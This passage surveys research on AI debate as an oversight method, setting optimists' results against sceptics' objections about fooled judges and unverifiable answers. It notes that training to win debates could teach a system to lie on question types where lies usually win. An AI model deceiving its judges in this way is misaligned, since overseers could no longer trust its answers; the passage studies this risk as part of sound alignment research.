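Irving and colleagues' original hope for debate doesn't require the finder to win every time. If lies win 40% of debates and truthful answers win 60%, the judge is often wrong, but a system trained to win still does better by telling the truth. Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation supports a similar optimism about critique. Kenton and colleagues see their results as encouraging for debate as a training method. Carro and colleagues consider debate a viable way for people to oversee AI, though they are more doubtful about AI judges.

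Sceptics can reply that averages hide the cases that matter most. If lies win 60% of the time on one kind of question, training will teach the system to lie on those questions, even if honesty wins overall. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measure average performance, not how judges would do against the most misleading claims a debater could choose. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers every question, but only if the arguments aren't too sensitive and the judge gets the final small claim right.

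Barnes and Christiano doubt that enough important arguments are of that kind. Liu and colleagues doubt that people judge debates reliably. They don't consider debate hopeless, though, and suggest giving judges explicit criteria and checklists. Holland and colleagues' worry would remain even if judges reached the correct verdict every time.

The optimists and sceptics overlap. Christiano helped write both the original proposal and the main objection to it, and Irving has worked on two of the replies. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about how often useful conclusions rest on robust arguments. The experiments so far provide little evidence on this, because most of them used short questions with known answers.

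Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate also helps when nobody can verify the answer. In their experiment, a computer compared each final answer with the correct one, so they could see when the judge had been fooled. Developers most want to use debate on tasks where no such check is available.
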